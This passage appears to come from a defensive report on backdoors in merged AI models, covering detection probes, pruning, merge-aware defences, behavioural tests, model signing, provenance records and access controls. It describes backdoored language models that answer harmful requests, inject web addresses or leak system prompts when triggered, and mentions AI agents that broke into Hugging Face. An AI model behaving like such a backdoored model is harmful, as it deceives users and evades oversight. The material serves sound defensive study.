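*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Words other than the original trigger also made the backdoored models it tested answer harmful requests, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A scanner checking for such a backdoor would need to find only one of several working triggers. The two sets of results come from different backdoors, so someone merging models can't know which set applies to the model they are checking.

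Defenders can also try to detect when a model switches to its hidden behaviour, without searching for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments with linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations while it runs. The probes separated imminent misbehaviour from normal operation with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99 times in 100. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. The experiments used models that researchers had backdoored under controlled conditions. A probe also cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, which may be after release.

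### Pruning, further training and distillation

A team that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one anyway. The common method for image classifiers, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate, because the backdoor may depend on them. It then trains the model a little more to repair the damage. The team needs the weights and some clean examples.

Fine-pruning damaged the BadMerging models far more than it damaged the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues assumed the defender already knew which model was malicious. When they pruned the attacker's model before merging, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, while attack success dropped by only 0.5 points on CIFAR100 and 1 point on ImageNet100. When they pruned the merged model instead, attack success dropped by about 11 points on CIFAR100 and 0.7 points on ImageNet100, and accuracy was again below 50 percent.

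Merge Hijacking's backdoor was just as durable in language models. Fine-tuning the merged model on 100 clean examples from each of its three tasks left the attack success rate at 100 percent. Pruning a fifth of each layer afterwards also left it at 100 percent, and lowered accuracy on one of the tasks by about 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of repair on RogueMerge, applying each to the attacker's model before merging. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after the merge.

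| Repair | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.8 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean instructions | 98.3 | 49.0 | 58.3 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 59.8 | 45.0 | 65.5 | 74.0 |
| Pruning | Not tested | 45.0 | 63.0 | 37.3 |

Fine-tuning for longer brought no further improvement. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, removed a good part of the backdoor and lowered usefulness by at most 2 points. The model being imitated was a smaller Llama model with three billion weights. But a web address still appeared in 60 percent of triggered answers, which is too often for the model to be released.

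Pruning cut system prompt extraction by more than half with almost no loss of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues say it reduced the attacks only slightly, but that is true only of prompt injection and jailbreaking. The defender in this test had examples of the attack to work with. That is realistic for system prompt extraction, because anyone can write a request for the hidden prompt, but a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't collect examples of it in the same way.

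More specialised training may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when its internal activations are disturbed, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. It warns that this doesn't certify a model as clean.

### Defences designed for merging

The methods covered so far treat the merged model or a contribution like any other model. A few defences instead use the merging arithmetic. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes how few such defences exist and proposes one in which the defender trains an "anti-task vector" to oppose backdoors and merges it into the finished model.

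The idea builds on the subtraction defence of Pawlak and colleagues. The defender doesn't know the attacker's backdoor vector, so they make a substitute. They train one model with a simple backdoor of their own, such as a white square in the picture, and one without it. They then subtract the difference between the two models' weights from the merged model. This helps more when the two backdoors change the weights in similar ways. The defender needs the base model and a dataset, which doesn't have to be the attacker's.

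Pawlak and colleagues tested it on their merges of ten image classifiers, against BadMerging and a stronger attack that combines several of BadMerging's backdoor vectors. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack and defence | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, no defence | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| White-square vector subtracted | 20.7 | 66.8 |
| BadNets vector subtracted | 16.6 | 65.3 |
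| Combined attack, no defence | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| White-square vector subtracted | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| BadNets vector subtracted | 89.2 | 99.9 |

In tests against BadMerging, the defence lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so there is little reason not to use it. But two thirds of the attacks on ImageNet100 still worked, and the stronger attack was almost unaffected. The paper's abstract says the defence "remains effective even when the backdoor threat is entirely unknown", which overstates how well it works against the stronger attack.

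*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more selective method called Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). For each task, DAM searches for a small change to the images that disturbs the merged model and uses it as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then resets the weights most sensitive to that change to their base-model values, along with weights where the contributed models interfere with one another. The merging party needs all the checkpoints and some unlabeled images for each task.

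Resetting a weight removes every change the contributor made to it. In the earlier example of a backdoor vector, resetting the weight from 1.9 to 1.0 would remove the skill along with the backdoor. DAM therefore has to select weights that matter more to the backdoor than to the skill, and a stricter setting lowers accuracy more.

In the main test, Yang and colleagues merged six image classifiers. Two had backdoors made with TrojVit, an attack designed for this type of image model. The figures below cover only the two tasks with backdoors.

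| Method | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models, not merged | 33.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple averaging | 93.1% | 79.0% |
| Fisher merging | 59.6% | 78.5% |
| Concrete, the best ordinary method for accuracy over all six tasks | 70.8% | 88.7% |
| DAM | 64.5% | 89.8% |

DAM improved on Concrete by about 6 points, but attacks still succeeded nearly twice as often as on the clean models. On one of the two tasks, recognising satellite pictures, attacks succeeded 85.6 percent of the time. Fisher merging, which isn't meant as a defence, had a lower attack success rate but much worse accuracy.

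When four of the six models were backdoored, DAM reduced attack success on their tasks to 34.0 percent, compared with 44.5 for Concrete and 22.4 for clean models. Three repair methods that use labelled data did little to repair the merged model in either test, except that SAU came within 5 points of DAM when there were four backdoors. Yang and colleagues also report that DAM worked against BadVit, another attack on image models.

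They then added BadMerging to merges that DAM was already protecting from TrojVit. The average attack success rate over all six tasks rose from 35.8 to 36.4 percent with two backdoored models, and from 36.1 to 37.1 percent with four. This is the best result here for any defence against BadMerging, but it measures only the harm added to merges already under attack, so it doesn't show how well DAM would work against BadMerging alone.

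DAM did best when the merge also included a clean model for each task that had a backdoored one. The average attack success rate with two backdoored models was then 24.5 percent, close to the 24.8 percent for clean models that had not been merged. Plain averaging of the same models gave 29.5 percent. So someone merging models may get more protection from adding a second, independent model for each task than from using a more sophisticated merging method, provided that the second model is clean.

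These experiments all used image classifiers. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. It assumes an automated service that combines checkpoints from public repositories and stores its own trusted copy of the base model separately from those checkpoints. A team that downloads the base model from the same hub as the checkpoints doesn't meet that condition until it has checked its copy.

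### Testing what the models do

In a behavioural test, the defender gives the model inputs and checks its answers, without needing a theory about where a backdoor sits in the weights. These tests are good at finding harmful behaviour that appears without a secret trigger. If a model does something wrong on 1 percent of ordinary prompts, a test with 300 random prompts has about a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The Dutch insurance company's few hundred claims questions would therefore be enough to find a fairly rare fault, as long as the company could recognise a wrong answer.

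The test would not reveal the "GoodMagic" backdoor, because none of its claims questions contains that word. Running 30,000 questions instead of 300 wouldn't change this.

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks that work without a trigger to attacks that need a secret one. They assumed that the defender tests both the attacker's contribution and the merged model for each kind of attack, using the same prompts the researchers used to measure the attacks. When jailbreaking or system prompt extraction worked without a trigger, the defender would see the high success rates and reject the model. When the harmful behaviour depended on a trigger, success rates in the defender's tests were within 3.5 points of a clean model's. With the trigger, these attacks were about as strong as those that needed no trigger.

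Passing a thorough safety test is good evidence that a merge hasn't made the model generally easier to misuse, but only weak evidence that the model has no backdoors. A team that reports both as "passed safety testing" misleads its customers about backdoors.

### Why the parts and the merged model both need tests

Testing contributed models before merging them shows who supplied a faulty one. It can also save work by excluding poor models, such as LoBAM's backdoored language model.

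A contribution's test results don't carry over to the merged model, because merging can weaken safety training even without an attacker. Contributions can also pass every test separately but be harmful when combined, so approving each one isn't enough to approve the merged model.

A backdoor in one contributor's model can also compromise another contributor's task. Yang and colleagues call this backdoor transfer and found it in SVHN, a task in which the model reads house numbers. The clean SVHN model gave the attacker's answer for 36.2 percent of pictures with a trigger. Simple averaging with five other models, two of them backdoored, raised the rate to 73.2 percent. With four backdoored models in the merge, it was 89.1 percent. With DAM, the rates were 47.1 and 57.6 percent, respectively.

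The SVHN model read house numbers correctly on its own, so it would have passed a separate test of each contributor's model, but the merged model misread them. The merging party should therefore test the merged model on every task, including those from contributors it trusts.

A clean result for the merged model doesn't show that its parts are clean either. In the toy example of dilution, the backdoor didn't activate at a coefficient of 0.3 but did at 0.5. If the team later drops two contributors, raises a coefficient or loads one adapter separately, it has a different model and needs to repeat the tests.

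### Checking inputs and answers in use

Some defences try to detect the trigger or its effects while people use the model, without examining or changing the weights. Scale-up, a method for images, compares the model's answer for a picture with its answers for altered copies, because the answers tend to change differently when the picture contains a trigger. It needs access to the model's answers, and some clean pictures to set a threshold.

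Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that Scale-up would wrongly flag 10 percent of clean pictures. It still missed between 27 and 61 percent of BadMerging's triggered pictures, or 43.5 percent on average. If 10 pictures in 10,000 carried the trigger, the filter would flag about 999 clean pictures and catch five or six triggered ones, so false alarms would far outnumber real detections, as with the file scanners.

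For text, an operator can have another language model rewrite each input before the merged model reads it. Rewriting with GPT-3.5-turbo often removed the rare letters that triggered Merge Hijacking, and the attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to between 38 and 45 percent. Accuracy was at most 3.8 points below that of a clean merge. The operator has to pay for a second model on every request, and a claims handler might not want a customer's words rewritten.

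CleanGen checks the merged model's output instead. It compares each token, as it is generated, with what a second, reference model would have written, and replaces suspicious ones. This completely stopped Merge Hijacking's fixed answer, but accuracy on recognising hateful tweets fell from 84.8 to 56.8 percent, which is close to useless for a yes-or-no question. When the attacker wanted a wrong label instead of an odd word, about 70 percent of attacks still succeeded, probably because a wrong label looks like a normal answer. The reference model also has to be free of the same backdoor, so it shouldn't come from the same contributors.

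### Repeating the merge without each contributor

A team that finds harmful behaviour in a merged model can look for its source by repeating the merge without each contributor in turn and rerunning the test that exposed the problem. If the behaviour disappears only when one contribution is missing, that contribution is the likely source.

The merging itself costs little under averaging or task arithmetic. If the other coefficients stay the same, the team can take the finished model and subtract one scaled task vector:

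merge without contributor *i* = merged model − coefficient of *i* × task vector of *i*

For a model with eight billion weights, this takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, and each result takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Methods such as TIES and AdaMerging take more work because removing one contributor changes how they treat the others, so the team has to rerun the whole method.

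Testing usually takes more time. Suppose a team has ten contributors and a test of 5,000 prompts that take two seconds each. One run takes about 2.8 hours, so leaving out each contributor in turn takes ten runs, or about 28 hours. Leaving out every possible pair would take 45 runs, or 125 hours. The team can save most of this time by first running only the prompts that produced the harmful behaviour.

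When the team removes a contributor's model from the merge, it should keep the remaining coefficients fixed. Otherwise, it may confuse the effect of removing that model with the effect of increasing the other coefficients. For example, the toy backdoor does not fire in an average of three models. If the team removes an honest contributor and averages the remaining two, the attacker's coefficient rises from one third to one half, and the backdoor fires. Someone looking only at that result might conclude that the honest contributor's model had specifically counteracted the backdoor, when the attacker's changes were just less diluted in an average of two.

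Removing one contributor at a time can also wrongly clear everyone. If two contributors unknowingly fine-tuned the same poisoned checkpoint, the backdoor may keep working until both of their models are removed. The method doesn't help against a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because every version of the merge will pass a test that lacks the trigger.

If the harmful behaviour survives every removal, the team should also test the base model by itself, since every version of the merge contains it at full strength.

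## Signatures and records of origin

A team that knows exactly which file it should have received can compare that file with the one that arrived and reject any mismatch, without searching for signs of tampering. Several kinds of record help with this, but each has limitations.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two files are identical | Who made the file |
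| Digital signature | Who signed a file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether the model is safe |
| Pinned version | A program gets the same version every time | Whether that version was good |
| Bill of materials | What somebody says a model is made from | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Build provenance | Which inputs and process the builder reports | Whether the inputs were clean |

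### File hashes

The digital fingerprints described in earlier sections are hashes. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file is a two-line configuration or a 16-gigabyte checkpoint. Changing one weight from 1.6 to 1.9 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The team has to get the correct hash from somewhere an attacker can't reach. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A mismatch also doesn't show how much changed, since fixing a typo in a file's description alters the hash as completely as adding a backdoor.

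### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder who changes the file invalidates the signature and can't make a new one in the signer's name without the private key.

A signature does not show that a model is safe. If the attacker in *RogueMerge* had signed the malicious contribution, the signature would still have been valid. A signature also doesn't cover anything that happened before signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could alter it between training and publication.

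### How OpenSSF model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing models, called OMS, and a program that implements it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the process, which has five steps:

1. The program lists the model's files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
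2. It computes a hash for each file. For very large files it can hash portions separately, which is faster.
3. The signer signs the whole list, using a private key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that expires quickly, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log also records the signing.
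4. The program saves the list and signature in a separate file and leaves the model's own files as they were.
5. The user gives the program the model, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if everything matches.

Because the list covers more than the weights, a changed chat template would also fail the check. But the user has to know in advance who should have signed the model. If they copy the expected identity from an attacker's model card, the check will confirm only that the attacker signed the model.

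CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. Loading a pickle file runs its code, so verifying it afterward would be too late.

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, users can tell the program to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not on the signed list. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes there, but it would also let through an added `None.py`, the file used to exploit one of the Diffusers flaws.

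### How many models carry signatures

The signing program had reached version 1.1.1 by December 2025, and a package index still listed that version, as *model-signing 1.1.1*, in May 2026.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's model hub, Kaggle, has integrated OMS too, but then describes an experiment with a prototype. In that prototype, the hub signed each model automatically under the uploader's account, so the uploader had nothing extra to do.

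The available counts for Hugging Face predate OMS and cover a different method, in which developers sign each change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes from 2023. About 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, which is about one for every 6,800 changes. The researchers couldn't determine why the rest failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. OMS adoption may be quite different, but signing was clearly uncommon among Hugging Face users.

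The same study found that 97.1 percent of files on Maven Central, a site for Java software that requires signatures, were signed in 2023. Only 72.9 percent of those signatures were valid, and most of the rest failed because of expired or missing keys. On Docker Hub, where signing was optional, only 1 percent of releases were signed, but all of those signatures were valid because the signing tool didn't let users upload bad ones. To get reliable signatures, a hub probably needs both a signing requirement and a tool that handles the signing, as in the Kaggle prototype. News of attacks seems to have much less effect. The study found no discernible increase in signing after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply chain attacks in history.

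### Pinned versions

Hugging Face computes the identifier of each saved version from the repository's contents and history, so a pinned version can't change. A program that requests "main" or a tag instead may get different files later, as happened with Trivy.

Merging is another reason to pin the base model. Suppose its developer releases an update that raises the first weight in the toy model from 1.0 to 1.1. Contributor A fine-tuned the old version to 1.6, so A's task vector for that weight is +0.6. A merging party that subtracts the new base model gets +0.5 instead, and makes the same error of 0.1 for every other contributor. The merged model is then wrong even without an attack, and no one else can reproduce it from the old version.

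Tool versions need to be pinned as well. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) converted one model from a pinned Hugging Face version and got the exact file its publisher had released. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the hash of the whole file would not have matched.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The AI version adds details such as base models, datasets, licences and known limitations. After an incident, a company could search these lists for a bad component instead of asking every team what it had used.

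The lists depend on information about each model that is often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave the bills an average completeness score of 54.3 out of 100. That score overstates how much they record about a model's origins because, before penalties, 20 of the 100 points are for fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which don't describe how the model was made. Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything meaningful. About 39 percent of the bills named a dataset.

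The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 bills, although many model cards discuss intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results.

A complete bill of materials can still be false, since an attacker is unlikely to disclose that a dataset is poisoned. *TAIBOM* (2025) argues that existing bills lack verifiable guarantees and proposes adding signed statements about the data, code and models. A signature would show who made a claim, which is useful if the claim turns out to be a lie.

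### Extending build provenance to training

Build provenance describes how someone made a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used framework for it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that a SLSA record names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated build that produced a package. A training run can supply the same sort of information:

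| Software build | Training run |
|---|---|
| Version of the source code | Version of the training code |
| Hashes of the dependencies | Hashes of the base model, datasets and libraries |
| Build settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, random seed |
| Identity of the build server | Identity of the training cluster |
| Hash of the package | Hash of the checkpoint |

Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA already has general-purpose fields for inputs and settings. It has no rule requiring particular entries for models. In a GitHub proposal, a developer posting as ralphbean suggests keeping provenance records and bills of materials beside the OMS signature, and asks whether the signature should cover them too. If it doesn't, someone could remove an inconvenient record without invalidating the signature.

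The Dutch insurance company could include a hash of its claims records without revealing them. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm that the company had kept the same data, but not to determine whether someone had doctored a record before training began.

The value of the record also depends on who writes it. If the training cluster produces and signs it automatically, an engineer can't easily leave out a dataset. If the engineer fills it in afterwards, it is only that engineer's signed statement. With software, outsiders can often make a further check by rebuilding a program and comparing the result. According to a figure cited by Liu and Tsai, this works for more than 96 percent of packages in one version of the Linux distribution Debian. But few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run, and many wouldn't get identical weights if they did.

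### Why a merge breaks the chain

Suppose contributors A, B and C sign the checkpoints from the toy example, whose first weights are 1.6, 1.3 and 0.7. Simple averaging gives a merged model whose first weight is 1.2. The merged model is a new file with a new hash, so the three signatures can't be used to verify it, although they are still valid for the original checkpoints.

Whoever merges the models can sign the result. CoSAI recommends signature chaining, in which a derived model's signature refers to the signed models it came from. With fine-tuning, this gives a chain from parent to child. A merge has several parents, some of which may also be merges, so the record becomes a family tree. OpenSSF also advises verifying a model before using it as an input, since signing the output doesn't fix any problems in the inputs.

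But the merging party's signature doesn't prove that the inputs produced the output. If a tampered merging program added 0.3 after averaging, the first weight would be 1.5 instead of 1.2, and the company would sign that file as readily as the correct one. Liu and Tsai make the same argument about quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save space. A dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. To catch this, somebody has to redo the calculation from the signed inputs and compare the results.

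### An example of a merge record

The record below would let somebody do that. It describes a merge of A, B and C using DARE, which deletes changes at random. The entries are invented and the hashes shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Version 4e1c…, hash 9b20… |
| Contribution A | Hash 51fa…, signature verified |
| Contribution B | Hash e803…, signature verified |
| Contribution C | Hash 27bd…, signature verified |
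| Merging method | DARE, keeping 80 percent of changes, then task arithmetic |
| Coefficients | A 0.3, B 0.3, C 0.3 |
| Random seed | 42 |
| Software | Merging tool 2.3.1, with hashes of the tool and its libraries |
| Calculation | 32-bit numbers on an x86 processor, rounded to 16 bits at the end |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Copied from the base model, hashes 70c6… and a91e… |
| Merged model | Hash c77d… |
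| Signed by | The company's release account |

The seed is the starting value for the program's random choices. For the first weight, DARE either deletes each change or enlarges it, taking +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3 to +0.75, +0.375 and −0.375. If it deletes only B's change with seed 42, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.375) = 1.1125. With another seed, it might delete only C's change, giving 1.0 + 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.375) = 1.3375. Three contributions with eight billion weights each require 24 billion such choices, and a checker can use the seed to repeat them all without a stored list. The checker also needs the same software version, because another version may draw different random numbers from the same seed.

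The recorded coefficients must be exact. If a company used one third but wrote down 0.333, the checker would compute slightly different weights and get a completely different hash.

### Who can repeat a merge

Anyone who has the record, all the input files and matching software can repeat the merge. For three contributions to a model with eight billion weights, the inputs take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and merging them takes far less computation than training. Getting access to the files is harder. If a partner's checkpoint is confidential, the company's customers can't repeat the merge, though an auditor bound by contract could.

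Even when someone reruns a computation honestly, the result can differ, because computers round as they calculate. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 101. Two programs that add the same contributions in a different order can therefore get different totals.

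Rounding differences stay tiny in a plain average. TIES can magnify them because it chooses between the upward and downward changes to each weight. If the upward changes to a weight total 0.3000 and the downward ones 0.3001, a rounding difference could reverse the choice and move the weight the other way.

Liu and Tsai tested whether quantization produces identical files. Repeated runs of the same program on the same machine did. With the program's default settings, two kinds of computer produced different files for three of the four formats tested. Turning off one way of combining a multiplication and an addition made the files match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

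Liu and Tsai also examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in the GGUF format. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the settings that matter. They still managed to reproduce some files by guessing. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, they reproduced one using only the model cards. After they supplied two missing details, the compiler setting and the number format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven.

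The record must include some intermediate results because nobody else can recompute them exactly. Many conversions use measurements of which weights matter most, taken by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai repeated these measurements for one model with the same text. Their values differed from the publisher's by only about 0.005 percent, but using them changed 141 of the 335 tables of weights in the converted file. AdaMerging and RegMean also compute their coefficients from data, so whoever merges the models should save the final coefficients. A checker can then repeat the addition but can't confirm that the coefficients were a sensible choice.

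Liu and Tsai found that a checker who accepts small differences in place of an exact match leaves room for an attacker. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in the tested format, about two million small random edits could pass as honest variation. A few well-chosen edits did more damage. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for one word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks did not detect the change. It is safer to keep the same software and processor type so that the files match exactly.

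Liu and Tsai tested quantization, so their error rates don't apply to merging. In both cases, though, an exact match doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an honest rerun would reproduce one already in B's checkpoint.

### When the signer is malicious

An attacker can sign a backdoored model, including with a stolen account. Nesbitt notes that when someone uploads a release with a stolen token, the package registry gives it the same signature as a genuine release. The signature is therefore of very little use on the day of the attack, but it becomes useful once somebody discovers the problem.

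A signature helps investigators trace a file by connecting it to an account, and a public log shows when the signing happened. *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to monitor the log, where the owner of a stolen account might notice a signing they didn't make. An attacker who uses a false name may remain anonymous, but investigators can still find everything else signed from that account.

The hub can then withdraw the file and publish its hash so that people can find copies on their own disks, even renamed ones. The old signature still passes verification, so users also have to add the file or signer to their software's blocklist. A converted copy has a different hash, so finding it requires a record of the conversion.

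Finally, merge records make it possible to search for a model's descendants. Suppose B's checkpoint turns out to contain the toy backdoor. A search for the checkpoint's hash, e803…, finds the merge in the example record and another model that used that merge with a coefficient of 0.4. B's share of the second model is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

| Where B's checkpoint ended up | B's coefficient | Score with trigger |
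|---|---|---|
| Used by itself | 1 | +2.0 |
| Averaged with one other model | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| The merge in the example record | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| A second merge that used the first | 0.12 | −0.64 |

The team can use these numbers to decide where to start testing, but not to rule out a backdoor in the last two models, because a backdoor built for merging may work at low coefficients. With the record, the team can also work out exactly what B added, accounting for the changes DARE deleted, and subtract it. To do this, the team needs to keep a copy of the bad checkpoint somewhere safe.

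A search like this can find only descendants whose developers named their sources. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6 percent of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declared a base model. Some of the rest have no parent to declare, so the share of missing records is unknown. If 70 percent of developers named their sources, a search would reach only about a third of descendants three steps away (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), because every link must be recorded.

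Without records, investigators can compare the models' weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that checks whether two models share an origin. It compares features that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the relationships between the numbers that represent different words. But it treats models with identical designs as related before it examines any weights, although the article notes that a shared design doesn't prove the weights were copied. The tool would probably also be of little help in tracing one contributor to a merge, because all the contributors started from the same base model and would look related whether or not B was among them.

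## Access limits and monitoring of the shared workspace

Signatures and merge records help a team work out what went wrong. Access limits restrict what each person, program and AI agent may change, so less can go wrong. But these limits apply to accounts, and someone can contribute to a merge without having one. The stranger who uploaded the insurance-law adapter has no password for the Dutch company's server, yet the adapter can change the model as soon as the engineers merge it. These controls protect a merge from intruders and from careless or dishonest insiders, but they do little about a bad contribution that the team has chosen to accept.

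### Who may change what

A program one engineer runs on the Dutch company's shared server may be able to reach everything there. OWASP recommends dividing a development environment into separate areas and giving access only to people who work with the material in each. It points out that the usual standard for separating development from production fits AI badly, because the standard assumes that the sensitive data is in production. A separate training area also lets the team test data and models before bringing them in.

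The company might set its permissions like this:

| Account | Data area | Training area | Release area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read and change | No access | No access |
| Training job | Read | Save new checkpoints | No access |
| Merging job | No access | Read | Save a candidate model |
| Coding agent | No access | Propose code changes | No access |
| Release manager | No access | Read | Publish an approved candidate |

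Malicious code that took over the training job could then corrupt a checkpoint but not overwrite the published model. The corrupted checkpoint could still reach customers through the next merge, but only after the team had tested the merged model.

Programs use tokens to prove that they have these permissions. A narrow token allows one kind of action in one place, and a short-lived token expires soon after it is issued. LiteLLM's attacker used a master key 136 days after it entered a public repository, so a key that expired after a month would have been useless by then. Expiry helps less when thieves act quickly. Investigators saw LiteLLM's October attacker testing stolen cloud credentials after about four and a half hours, when a twelve-hour token would still have worked, though a one-hour token would have expired.

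OWASP advises separating the roles of author, reviewer and deployer for material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, such as its system prompt. The same division suits a model merge, with one engineer setting the coefficients, another reviewing them and a third publishing the model. A protected branch can enforce the review, because the code host refuses direct changes to the main version of the code and accepts only proposed changes that another account has approved.

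Branch protection covers the merging script, but teams often keep large weight files in ordinary storage, which needs its own access limits. An administrator can usually switch branch protection off, so an intruder who steals an owner's token may be able to disable it. Approval by a second account adds little if one intruder can steal both accounts' tokens, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Reviewers could approve changes with a physical security key, which malware can't copy from a server.

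### Loading files and connecting to the internet

An isolated machine for opening unfamiliar files is also a good place to test them. OWASP suggests running an untrusted model there on standard or random inputs and watching its resource use, its requests to the operating system and its network traffic. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025, updated March 2026) similarly advises organisations to quarantine outside data on dedicated isolated systems and test it before moving it anywhere else.

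The company could open each file in a temporary virtual machine with no access tokens or internet connection, export only the weights as safetensors, and then delete the machine. Malicious code in a pickle file could then run without reaching the claims records, but a backdoor in an adapter's weights would remain.

Servers that do need a connection can be restricted to a list of permitted addresses. The choice of addresses matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July stored stolen data on Hugging Face itself. A training server allowed to download models from the hub may also be able to upload to it. The company can avoid this by having a separate machine download approved models and packages, and letting the training servers read only from that copy. Someone then has to approve each new package, which will annoy engineers who are used to installing packages freely.

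### What confidential computing adds

Encryption ordinarily protects data in storage and in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to calculate with it. Confidential computing also protects the data during the calculation. The processor reserves a part of memory, called a secure enclave, that the machine's administrators can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor can also sign a statement containing the hash of the program in the enclave, which lets an outsider check which program is running before sending it data.

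*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, recommends enclaves for keeping data private and unaltered during processing. Enclaves could ease the conflict between privacy and inspection in federated learning, where secure aggregation prevents the server from computing a median. An enclave could receive the five updates from the earlier example, compute their median of 1.0 and release only that value. Each participant could first confirm that the enclave was running the program they had all agreed on.

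Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct or that its inputs are clean. If B's checkpoint contains a backdoor, an enclave will still merge it. Participants also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Enclaves also make monitoring harder, because the operator can't see inside them.

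OWASP covers confidential computing in one sentence, which begins "If available and possible" and describes it as a way to hide data and parameters from a team's own engineers. The Dutch company would gain little from an enclave when merging public models on its own server. The case for an enclave is stronger when partners send confidential weights to a machine that none of them owns.

### From a baseline to a restored model

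Monitoring starts with a record of the normal state. OWASP advises saving fingerprints of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against them before release and after every update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry of tested and approved model versions. The company should also record hashes of its data and code, who has access to what, and which addresses its servers normally contact.

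The team logs every change to data, code, weights and permissions, including the time, the account, the job and the old and new hashes. Each coding agent needs its own account. The training servers should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. For data, the NSA recommends an append-only ledger in which whoever makes a change signs it, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Someone who steals a signing key could still make a change in its owner's name, but couldn't remove the entry afterwards.

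A useful alert rule would flag any checkpoint that changes when no training or merging job is running. OWASP gives the example of data manipulation outside office hours, but that is a weak sign of tampering on a server that trains overnight. It also suggests watching for unexpected changes in the training data or the model's loss, a measure of its errors during training. Such monitoring would probably catch sabotage more readily than a backdoor.

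False alarms limit how sensitive the rules can be. If the company logs 2,000 changes a day and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them, it gets ten false alarms. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes two and a half hours a day from a team of four.

When an alert looks serious, the team stops the job, revokes the tokens it used and keeps a copy of the machine's state for investigators. The system can stop the job automatically if stopping it by mistake would do little harm. For example, a training job that saves its progress every two hours loses at most two hours of work.

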